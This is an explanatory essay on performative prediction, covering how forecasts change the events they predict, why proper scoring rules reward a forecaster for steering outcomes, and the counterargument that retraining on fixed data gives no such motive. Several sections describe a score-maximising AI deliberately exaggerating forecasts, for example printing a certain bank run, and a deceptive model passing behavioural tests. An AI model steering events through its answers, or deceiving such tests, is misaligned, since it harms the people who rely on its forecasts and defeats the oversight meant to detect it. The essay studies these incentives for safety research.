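# Self-influencing prediction: how a forecasting system's outputs change the events it predicts

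## How a forecast can change the event it describes

A forecast about people can change what they do, and so change the event it describes. When a navigation service tells thousands of drivers that a side road is the fastest way home from a concert, they take the side road and it jams. When a bank's model rates a borrower as likely to default, the bank may charge them more interest, which makes default more likely. Both examples come from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the machine-learning research on the subject. That research dates from 2020 and calls the phenomenon performative prediction, but economists and sociologists had been arguing about it since the 1920s. The forecaster can be a person, a polling firm, an AI system or anything else that outputs a probability or a value for a future event.

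### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, a rush of depositors to get their money out. Readers look at the number when they decide whether to withdraw. The true probability of a run therefore depends on the number in print, and Oesterheld and colleagues give the dependence a formula:

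f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The reaction function f maps a forecast to the true probability of the event once that forecast is public. The formula is an illustration and has not been fitted to a real bank. A few values show how it behaves.

| Announced probability p | True probability f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
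| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 |

When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets in the formula is zero, so f(p) = p. A forecast with this property is self-consistent (also called a "fixed point" or "performatively stable"), meaning that it is still correct after it is announced. The newspaper can therefore print 10%, 60% or 90% about the same bank with the same assets and be exactly right each time. It cannot work out the correct figure from the bank's accounts alone, because there is no single correct figure until it prints a forecast.

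The three values differ in what happens after a small error. Suppose the newspaper aims for 0.6 but prints 0.5. The true probability is then 0.476. If the newspaper corrects its forecast to 0.476, the true probability becomes 0.446, and after ten such corrections the forecast is down to 0.116, approaching 0.1. If it starts by printing 0.7, the true probability is 0.718, and ten corrections raise the forecast to 0.88, approaching 0.9. The 60% forecast is correct but unstable, because repeated corrections move nearby forecasts further from it.

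This depends on the influence slope, which is the amount the true probability moves per unit change in the forecast, or the derivative of f. The slope is 0.4 at a forecast of 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6, and 0.64 at 0.9. With each correction, a small error near 0.1 shrinks to 40% of its size, while one near 0.6 grows by more than a fifth. A slope of zero means that the forecast has no effect on the event, as when predicting an eclipse. If the slope stays between −1 and 1 everywhere by a fixed margin, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, and repeated correction converges to it.

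The bank's reaction function slopes upward (apart from a negligible dip below 0.01), so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. A forecast is self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance of the predicted event. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance of a jam on some road is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the chance the service predicts. If the service predicts no chance of a jam, the actual chance is 80%, but if it predicts 80%, the actual chance falls to 32%. A forecast that makes the predicted event less likely in this way is self-defeating. This road still has a self-consistent forecast, at 50%, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

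The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Oesterheld and colleagues call any forecast that matches the truth after its announcement "self-fulfilling", which would include the 50% traffic forecast. It is safer to use "self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating" for the direction of a forecast's effect, and "self-consistent" for a forecast that turns out to be right.

### How the number reaches the event

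*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, argues that a forecast must meet a first requirement to change an event, which is that a person or machine treats it as credible and then uses it. According to the paper, people rely on a prediction not only because of evidence but also because its source has a reputation, because others are relying on it, or because it is the only one available.

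A forecast can be put to use in several ways. Readers may see it and change what they do, as the depositors did. The owner may act on it, as a lender does when it sets interest rates using default scores that borrowers never see. Outsiders may also obtain a leaked forecast, or infer it, and act on it. The owner's actions can have effects even when the forecast is secret, which is easy to overlook because an unpublished forecast seems harmless.

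A forecast can change the recorded outcome without changing the event itself. Suppose a police department's software predicts a high crime rate in one district, and the department sends extra patrols there. The police then record more crime than they otherwise would have, even if the amount of crime has not changed. The reaction function for recorded crime slopes upward, while the one for crime itself may be flat. Anyone measuring a forecast's influence has to specify which of the two they are measuring.

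### From Morgenstern's doubt to the proofs of 1954

In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast invalid. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which recounts his argument, adds that he believed this problem applied to predictions about the social world in general and distinguished them from predictions about nature.

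Two decades later the sociologist Robert Merton drew the same contrast using Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. The central parable of *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is again a bank run. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which makes it insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that provokes the behaviour that makes it true. He thought this dangerous because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof, and so perpetuate what he called "a reign of error". He mentioned the opposite case, which he named the suicidal prophecy, in a footnote.

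Merton's term "self-fulfilling prophecy" doesn't cover every forecast that makes its event more likely, and Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrowed it further with two tests. A different belief would have to have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief only reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this is the reason, so the convention fails the second test. The first test is built into the mathematics, since a reaction function gives the probability the event would have had if the forecast had been p. The mathematics doesn't require the second test, so it also covers forecasters that fully understand what their announcements do, and most of the worrying cases for AI are of that kind.

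In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, published formal replies to Morgenstern. Simon considered voters who flock to the candidate ahead in the polls or rally to the one behind. Both papers contain a proof that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome is bounded and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show the case of a single probability with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the true probability up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The reaction function is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the true probability cannot be lower than 0, and ends on or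 below it, because the true probability cannot be higher than 1. The line must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

Proving that a correct public forecast exists does not show that a forecaster can find it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. To compute it, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and a forecaster may never learn that. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people update their expectations after each error, and the forecaster's main obstacle depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. If many of them do the opposite, as drivers avoiding a jam do, the hard part is getting the private forecast right. If nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as depositors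 in a run do, the forecaster only needs to be believed, because a fully believed public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was available.

Other critics attacked the assumptions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues on philosophical grounds that Simon's proof depends mainly on sociological claims, which no theorem can establish. This objection seems half right. The theorem gives Simon the result he wanted if there is a continuous reaction function, but it gives no reason to think that an electorate reacts to a given poll in one definite way, let alone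 that its reaction varies continuously with the poll's figures.

The reaction to a forecast can jump at a threshold. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the published risk of a run reaches 50% and otherwise stays out, so that the true probability of a run is 90% for any forecast below 50% and 10% for any forecast of 50% or more. No single forecast is then self-consistent, but a forecaster can toss a coin between publishing 49% and 50%. Over many such cases, runs happen about half the time, which is very close to the average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a far more general result. For any reaction, including one with jumps, there are efficient methods for finding randomised forecasts that are calibrated, so that events given a probability of about 70% happen about 70% of the time. Perdomo also proved that calibrated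 forecasts can explain none of the variation in what happens. In the regulator example, the risk in each case is really 90% or 10%, but a reader who rounds the forecast learns only that it is about half.

### Paying for accuracy

Anyone who wants to reward a forecaster, or train an AI to forecast, needs a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The obvious rule, which gives a forecast of p a score of p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 expects a score of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is highest when they report p = 0.

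A proper scoring rule avoids this: the expected payment is highest for the honest report. The quadratic score is a standard example. For a yes-or-no event it pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not. When the true probability is q, the expected score works out as

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The middle term penalises the gap between the forecast p and the true probability q, and is zero when p = q. The last term penalises the event's own unpredictability, which the forecaster cannot change. It is largest for a coin flip and zero for a certainty. With q = 0.3, the honest report scores 0.58 on average, and a report of either 0.1 or 0.5 scores 0.50.

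This assumes that q is fixed. If the forecast affects the event, q becomes f(p), and the last term also depends on the forecast. The score-maximising forecast is the one with the highest expected score once its own effect is counted, and it need not be accurate. In the bank-run case, it is a forecast that a run is certain. Oesterheld and colleagues instead use self-consistency as their standard of honesty, because if f(p) can be far from p, a reader who sees p learns nothing reliable about the risk.

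### The 2020 framework and its two targets

Machine learning research had mostly assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the data. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues dropped that assumption. Their framework replaces the single number p with a model, written θ for the list of numbers that training adjusts. It replaces the reaction function with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that the world produces once model θ is in use. A model's risk is its average error on a given set of data, so Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of model θ on the data that results from using model φ. One might then want either of two things from a model.

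- A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data it brings about itself, with those data held fixed. No other θ gives a smaller Risk(θ, D(θ*)) than θ* does.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when every candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where θ appears twice.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the honest report earns the maximum expected score), a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. The optimal forecast is the one that maximises the expected score.

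Stability is the easier target to reach and to check. Developers routinely retrain a model on fresh data when the old data go out of date, and a stable model is one that this retraining leaves unchanged. The newspaper did a simple version of this when it repeatedly corrected its forecast, each time announcing the true probability from the previous round. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining converges to a single stable model when the data don't respond too strongly to a change of model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures the strength of that response (the counterpart of the influence slope), γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the loss gradient responds to a change in the data.

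An optimal model is harder to find than a stable one, because the data from one model do not show what would have happened under another. Its error can also be much lower. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods for aiming at the optimum directly. At a stable point, the data never contradict the model, partly because the model helped to produce them. Whether the optimum is a good target depends on how the model achieves its low error.

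### Influence and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the error of a new model θ, replacing a model φ already in use, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part falls when the model gets better at predicting the world as it is, which is ordinary learning. The part in brackets falls when the new model shifts the world towards data that it predicts more accurately, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

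The equation shows only how the error changed, and a model can shift the world in a convenient direction by accident. Influence means that an output affects the event. Steering, in the stricter sense that matters for judging a forecaster, means that the forecaster chose the output because of those effects, and not only because it was accurate. Suppose the newspaper's AI learned from old records in which nobody had published a forecast, and it prints 90% because this bank resembles ones that failed. Depositors panic and the bank goes under. The forecast strongly influenced the outcome, but the AI did not steer it. Another AI would be steering if it used the reaction function to calculate that either 10% or 90% would come true if printed, then printed 90% because it gains something from a run. Both systems would print the same number and be right, so their accuracy records would not distinguish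 them.

A forecast's influence can be useful. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, in order to help them. A district wants its help to make these forecasts wrong. Its decision to act on a forecast doesn't mean that the model selected the forecast to bring about that action. The same distinction between having influence and selecting outputs for their influence applies to an oracle, an AI system restricted to answering questions. Answers are an oracle's only means of acting on the world, and they have influence as soon as somebody relies on them. Whether the oracle steers events depends on how it selects its answers, which depends on what its training rewarded.

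## The case that rewarding accuracy rewards steering

Suppose a forecaster knows how people will react to each output it could pick, and always picks the one with the highest expected score. Under the quadratic score, it can reduce the penalty for error, as any forecaster can, but it can also reduce the penalty for unpredictability by pushing the true probability q towards 0 or 1. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the score this way and describe such a forecaster as manipulating towards easier problems.

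A forecaster can steer events without having any goal beyond its score. Greater skill doesn't prevent this and probably makes it worse, since a forecaster that understands people better also knows better which announcement will move them. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, conclude that such a forecaster is in effect an agent that tries to shape the world, even though it only answers questions.

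### Why extreme probabilities pay

Replacing the quadratic score with another strictly proper one doesn't remove the problem. Let G(q) denote the average score of an honest report when the true probability is q. For the quadratic score, G(q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 for a coin flip, 0.58 at q = 0.7, 0.82 at q = 0.9 and 1 for a certainty.

For a fixed report, the expected score is q times the score if the event happens plus 1 − q times the score if it doesn't, where q is the true probability. Plotted against q, this is a straight line, and each possible report has its own line. Under a strictly proper score, the honest report has a higher expected score than any other, so G(q) is the height of the highest line at q, and a different line is highest at each q. This makes G strictly convex (it curves upwards), so it can't peak between 0 and 1, and its highest point is at 0, at 1 or at both.

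Treutlein and colleagues use this to compare self-consistent forecasts. For any self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1, all the higher self-consistent forecasts score better, all the lower ones do, or both. If the scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike, the forecast farther from 50% always scores better. But some proper scoring rules are asymmetric. Under the rule with G(p) = p², the expected score rises with the event's probability, so a forecaster would gain by raising that probability from 10% to 50%, which makes the event harder to predict. The usual claim that such a forecaster makes the world more predictable is therefore true for symmetric rules, such as the quadratic and logarithmic ones, but only roughly true in general.

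The upward bend in G is hard to give up because it also rewards a forecaster for learning more. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% estimate, investigates, and learns whether the probability is 10% or 90%. Its expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If G were flat, investigating would not raise the expected score.

Treutlein and colleagues also compare forecasting to betting. A trader who buys tickets that pay $1 if a candidate wins, at every price up to her estimate of the chance, has a stake in the result. If buying one more ticket at slightly above her estimate makes a win more likely, the gain on her other tickets may exceed the small loss on that one. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market, so a forecaster has the same incentive without holding any tickets.

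### Forecasting 85% when 70% would be right

Take a candidate whose supporters turn out in larger numbers when she is ahead. For each percentage point that the forecast rises, her true chance of winning rises by 0.3 of a point, and a forecast of 70% is exactly right:

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7)

The influence slope is 0.3 everywhere, so 70% is the only self-consistent forecast. Under the quadratic score, the possible announcements compare as follows.

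| Announced p | True probability f(p) | Error penalty | Unpredictability penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.580 |
| 0.75 | 0.715 | 0.002 | 0.408 | 0.590 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.010 | 0.394 | 0.596 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.022 | 0.380 | 0.598 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.039 | 0.365 | 0.596 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.088 | 0.332 | 0.580 |

The highest-scoring forecast is 85%, after which she has a 74.5% chance of winning. That forecast overstates her chances by 10.5 points, yet it scores better than the self-consistent forecast, which would be accurate. Even a forecast of certain victory, which overstates her chances by 21 points, scores as well as the self-consistent one.

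Some exaggeration always improves the score here, as a small first step shows. Moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the true probability to 0.703. The error penalty rises from zero to about 0.0001, while the unpredictability penalty falls by 0.0024. The error penalty is negligible at first because it grows with the square of the error, whereas the fall in the unpredictability penalty is proportional to the size of the step from the start.

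To find where the two balance for any reaction function, put f(p) in place of q in the expected score and set the derivative to zero. Writing f for f(p) and f′ for the influence slope at p, this gives

−4(p − f)(1 − f′) − 2f′(1 − 2f) = 0.

When the brackets are multiplied out, the terms containing both f and f′ cancel. What remains, after dividing by 4, is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5).

The best-scoring forecast differs from the event's true probability by the slope times the forecast's distance from one half, which in the example is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. This formula applies when the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the slope is positive, the forecaster exaggerates, so a forecast above 50% is too high and one below 50% is too low.

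The reward for steering depends heavily on the slope. If the slope were 0.375 instead of 0.3, the best forecast would already be 100%, with a true probability of 81%. If it were 0.01, the best forecast would be 70.2%, and the extra score from steering would be about 0.000008. When influence is weak, the reward shrinks roughly with the square of the slope, so a forecaster that barely affects events would gain almost nothing by steering them and could improve its score much more by learning about the candidate.

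A forecaster can also steer by understating a probability. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers both forecasts that pull the event towards themselves, as here, and forecasts that make the event less likely the more confident they are. Suppose a candidate would have an 80% chance if nobody published a forecast, but supporters stay at home when a win looks safe. In Chan's model of this, announcing that she is certain to win cuts her chance to 50%, and milder forecasts reduce it less. The self-consistent forecast is about 73%. The best-scoring forecast is about 68%, which leaves her with a 76% chance because more of her supporters vote. Chan's own standard of honesty is the 80% chance she had before any forecast, which is an odd target because announcing it would reduce the true probability to 69%. By either standard, the forecaster scores best by understating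 her chances.

### The newspaper's best forecast is a certain run

Of the newspaper's three self-consistent forecasts of a bank run, 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82, and 60% has an expected score of 0.52. Printing 100% would make the true probability of a run 94.6% and give an expected score of 0.892. An AI that maximised its expected score would therefore print 100%, making a run almost certain at a bank that would have had a 90% chance of avoiding one if the newspaper had printed 10%.

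A calm forecast of about 3% also scores better than the honest one, but it earns only 0.844. The panic forecast wins because readers' reactions can bring the probability within 5.4 points of 100%, but only within about 8 points of 0%. The score doesn't account for the depositors' savings, so the same AI would have reassured everyone if the formula had made calm slightly more predictable than panic.

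### How general the problem is, and how large

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two results about whether the best-scoring forecast can be self-consistent. The first is that, for any strictly proper score and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function with slope below 1 for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet another forecast scores higher. The proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true, f(p) = p. Because G bends upwards, some other forecast scores higher there than the chosen one. They then tilt the reaction function very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast remains self-consistent. The other forecast is now a little inaccurate, but its score drops so little that it is still higher.

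The second result shows that this isn't limited to a few contrived cases. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, from any distribution that doesn't concentrate on particular combinations of value and slope, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring. For the quadratic score, the gap formula shows why. The self-consistent and best-scoring forecasts can coincide only if the self-consistent forecast is exactly 0.5 or the slope there is exactly zero, and with probability 1 a random function meets neither condition.

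This theorem concerns exact equality, so if 70% would be right, a best-scoring forecast of 70.2% fails just as one of 85% does. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also bound the error. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most half the largest slope, L. If L is below 1, the forecast is also within L/(2 − 2L) of the self-consistent one. For the candidate, the error is 10.5 percentage points against a limit of 15, and the distance from the self-consistent forecast is 15 points against a limit of 21.

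The logarithmic score produces a smaller error, at most about 0.22 times the slope. This score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and standard language-model training uses its negative as a loss. The best log-score forecast for the candidate is about 79.5%, when her true chance is 72.8%. The error falls from 10.5 points to less than 7, partly because the penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty.

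In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with straight-line reactions, the worst cases reached these bounds for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the largest error falls, because a public that makes almost any forecast come true also keeps the error small. But the forecaster can still shift the probability a great deal. Another of their constructions has a single self-consistent forecast, at 80%, and a slope of 0.97 below it. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true probability drops to 2.4%. The quadratic score is then 0.952, against 0.68 for the self-consistent forecast. The forecaster is wrong by only 2.4 points, so its record would look excellent to anyone auditing its accuracy, even though it has shifted the event's probability by almost 78 points.

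For events with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions over five outcomes and searched for the best forecast under the quadratic score. They abandoned 52 searches that ran past two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, was 0.100. A forecast that put 9 percentage points too much on one outcome and a little over 2 too few on each of the other four would have about that error. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The best forecast was on average 0.152 from the self-consistent one.

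The error correlated more strongly with the self-consistent forecast's distance from an even spread over the outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31). The general error bound was far above the actual error, by 0.40 on average. Forecasts had a lot of influence in these random worlds. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies an average influence of about 0.56, on a scale where 1 means that the true probabilities can move as far as the forecast does. The simulations show what a score-maximiser would do with that much influence, but they don't measure how much influence real forecasts have.

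### Scores that repair the problem, and what they cost

Someone who pays for forecasts of a yes-or-no event can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use a score whose penalty for a given small error grows exponentially with the forecast probability. A constant K sets the growth rate, and the error is at most the largest slope divided by K.

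The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the probability. To keep the error below one percentage point when the slope can reach 0.3, K must be 30. The penalty for a small mistake is then about 148 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 26 billion times as large at 90% as at 10%. Nobody could pay a human forecaster on such a scale. An AI trained with this score might learn to be careful only where the stakes are high, and Treutlein and colleagues also expect numerical problems. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score with the same guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, even among moderate probabilities such as those between 25% and 75%.

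The exponential score also rewards the highest self-consistent forecast most, so the newspaper's AI would now print something very close to 90%. The forecast would be accurate, and the bank would probably fail. If the two outcomes swapped roles in the score, the AI would print roughly 10% instead. Whoever designs the score therefore has to know which outcome is good, and is then rewarding a result as well as a forecast.

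With three or more outcomes, even this repair fails. For any limit on the slope, there is a level of accuracy that no proper score can guarantee. The possible forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and the honest score G forms a bowl-shaped surface above it, with contour lines along which G is constant. A forecaster can move its report along a contour and lose almost nothing in score. If people react to that move in a way that shifts the true probabilities toward higher values of G, the forecaster gains by misreporting. With only two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, so there is no contour to move along. The guaranteed error in the proof is small, about 0.013 times the slope when influence is weak, so the theorem rules out a perfect score but still allows quite good ones.

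Chan considers auditing the forecaster, which then pays an expected fine that grows with the distance between its report and the true probability. In the candidate example, using a quadratic score that runs from −1 to 0, a fine equal to the squared distance lowers the best forecast from 85% to 74.3%, and a fine five times as large lowers it to 71.1%. No finite fine lowers it to 70% while the proper score is in place. Replacing the score with a fixed salary does, because the fine is then the forecaster's only incentive. Chan points out, though, that such an audit requires some knowledge of the true probability, and that it's unclear how to fine an algorithm.

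The repair by Boeken and colleagues seems to me the most principled. It bases the forecaster's payment on the error term alone. They first prove, for a broad class of settings, that no ordinary score can guarantee correct forecasts when forecasts have effects. They then leave that class by letting the payment depend on several outcomes that follow the same forecast. Suppose the forecaster announces 85% for each of 100 similar, independent cases, and the event happens in 74 of them. The squared error is (0.74 − 0.85)², or 0.0121. Part of that is luck in the sample, which the payer corrects for by subtracting 0.74 × 0.26 / 99, leaving about 0.010. On average this procedure gives the true squared error, and it works with as few as two cases. The payment no longer depends on how unpredictable the event is, so the forecaster gains nothing by pushing probabilities to extremes. In the candidate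 example, a forecast of 70% now earns more than one of 85%.

Strictly, ordinary scores reward steering because they mix accuracy with predictability, not because they reward accuracy itself. They mix the two because a single outcome doesn't show how much of a bad score came from error and how much from chance. When a lender announces the same default risk for hundreds of similar borrowers, whoever scores the forecasts can separate error from chance. That isn't possible for an election or a run on a particular bank, which happens only once. Even if a newspaper's forecasts of a bank run could be scored on error alone, every self-consistent forecast would have zero error, so the newspaper would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90% if both were self-consistent.

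### From one probability to powerful predictors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the worry to AI systems that can predict large parts of the world. Its example is a model trained on historical market data and news that predicts a share price a year ahead. Its users trade on the prediction, and the model takes this into account. It could then predict a fall that leads its users to sell, and their selling would cause the fall. A model that maximises accuracy would look for predictions like this, which are hard to avoid fulfilling once published.

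They think the danger grows with the system's reach, because the easiest worlds to predict are very stable ones, and "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". One objection is that people wouldn't carry out a plan if the model predicted disaster. Hubinger and colleagues answer that this only limits the model to futures that look good to the people reading the forecasts, and people are poor judges of distant and unfamiliar futures. A forecast that looks bad can also come true if each person gains by acting on it. For example, a shareholder who reads that the price will fall is better off selling, even if all the shareholders would prefer that nobody sold.

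They also point to effects that a single-forecast model leaves out. A system that reads its own earlier answers might choose answers that make later questions easier. It might also influence how many questions people ask. Other AI systems might predict its output and act on their predictions, so even an answer that no human reads could have effects.

I find the share-price case much easier to accept than the one about dead humans. A score covers only the quantity being forecast, so a system scored on predicting a share price scores better when the price is predictable, but gains nothing from predictable people unless they affect the price. The system can also bring about only the outcomes that some forecast would cause. In the candidate example, no forecast takes her chances below 49% or above 79%. Treutlein and colleagues accept that one yes-or-no answer may not change the world much, and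 expect the influence to build up over many predictions, or over predictions with many possible outcomes. The catastrophic version is therefore a claim about systems whose outputs are rich, widely trusted and scored on very broad outcomes. The mathematics applies to such systems, but we can't work out from it how far their influence would extend.

Hubinger and colleagues propose a pair of tests. In the first, researchers tell a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then ask it about something complicated that those people will do later, such as which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A steering model should favour simple experiments, because their results are easy to predict. In the second, researchers ask the same question but tell the model that everyone will ignore its answer. If the model no longer favours simple experiments, it may be choosing its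 answers for their effects.

The comparison is a good idea, but a positive result would be ambiguous. A model that is trying to be helpful might also suggest simpler experiments when it believes that people will run them, because simple experiments are more likely to work. A better version would offer experiments that are equally easy to run and differ only in how predictable their results are. A negative result would also be inconclusive, because a deceptive model could give whatever answers avoid detection. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem for all tests of behaviour. They add that the model must not have been trained on such questions, since training could produce the desired answers without removing the underlying tendency.

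All of these theorems assume a forecaster that knows the reaction function, or at least has beliefs about it, and that maximises its expected score with its own effects counted. Oesterheld and colleagues state this assumption openly, and Treutlein and colleagues list score maximisation among the assumptions that may be inaccurate. A forecaster that treated the true probability as fixed while choosing its report would settle only on a self-consistent forecast, even with the same score and the same influence. The theorems don't show whether training produces a forecaster that counts its own effects. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that historical data give a model no incentive either way, because the model's predictions never affected the events in those data.

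## The case that training on fixed data gives no motive to steer

An AI usually learns to forecast elections by training on past ones. It outputs a probability for each election, and the training procedure compares that probability with the recorded result and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The result was recorded before the model existed, so no output could have changed it. A forecast that would have swung the election if voters had read it gets the same score as one they would have ignored, so training neither rewards nor penalizes influence on events.

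Most AI models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers in whichever direction most improves the score on the training examples. For the candidate whose supporters turn out when she is ahead, raising the forecast p changes the expected quadratic score in two ways. It moves p relative to the true probability q, which changes the score at a rate of −4(p − q). It also changes q through the voters, which adds (4p − 2) times the influence slope, the rate at which q changes with p. Maximising the expected score requires both terms, but gradient descent on recorded results includes only the first, because the forecast can't change results that are already recorded.

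At a forecast of 70%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so a score-maximiser would raise its forecast, while ordinary training would leave it unchanged. At 85%, the forecast a score-maximiser would choose, the terms are −0.42 and +0.42 and cancel out. Ordinary training includes only the first term, so it lowers the forecast.

### Retraining leads to 70%, not 85%

The argument still holds when forecasts affect the data, as long as developers keep each batch of data fixed while they train on it. Suppose a company covers many races like this candidate's and publishes its first model's forecast of 50% in all of them. The candidates win 64% of the time. The company retrains on those results and publishes 64%, after which the candidates win 68.2% of the time. The next forecasts are 68.2% and 69.5%, and the series approaches 70%, with each round reducing the remaining gap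 to three tenths of its previous size. Nothing in the procedure moves the forecast past 70% towards 85%.

In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Carlos Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, proved that when the convergence condition ε < γ/β holds, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. For a single probability under squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the largest absolute value of the influence slope. The condition is then ε < 1, and εβ/γ is 0.3 for the candidate.

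They also proved that retraining can fail to settle if the response is any stronger than the condition allows. It can fail too if the loss function lacks either of the two regularity properties that the theorem assumes. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever the published risk of a run reaches 50%. If a model predicts 10%, runs follow at 90% of such banks. The next model, trained on those outcomes, predicts 90%, so the regulator steps in and runs follow at only 10%. The third model predicts 10% again, and the forecasts alternate between the two values forever, wrong by 80 percentage points each time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives another example in which no stable model exists.

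Miller and colleagues prove that the only stable model can be the worst-scoring one, by as wide a margin as one likes, so retraining need not maximise the score. In a simple example, a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5). Because the slope of 0.6 is below 1, retraining converges on the self-consistent forecast of 50%, which earns a quadratic score of 0.5. Every other forecast scores higher, and announcing either 0% or 100% would earn 0.6. A procedure that rewarded steering would not end up at the lowest-scoring forecast.

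### The same procedure can end in calm or panic

The theorem doesn't cover the newspaper's bank, because the influence slope exceeds 1 near the unstable forecast of 60%. If the first model announces a 59% chance of a run, and the developers retrain it twenty times, each time only to correct an error, the forecast falls to about 13%, on its way to 10%. If the first model announces 61%, the same process raises the forecast to about 86%, on its way to 90%. The difference of two percentage points, which could come from the choice of years in the archive, determines whether the bank probably survives or probably fails.

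A forecaster with no motive to steer can therefore have a great deal of influence, but the lack of a motive can still change the outcome. The score-maximising AI would forecast 100% from any starting point. The retrained model ends in calm if it starts below 60%, and its stable forecasts are accurate.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In October 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine whose answers affect what people do. Two days later John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered $100 for a clear explanation of how it could go wrong.

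Maxwell called current learning algorithms "dualist". If such an algorithm's training data describe the algorithm itself, it looks for patterns in that description as it would in any other. The machine's picture of the world might include a thing called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but nothing would mark this thing as "me". He also pointed out that a model can't use its own answer as an input before it has finished computing that answer.

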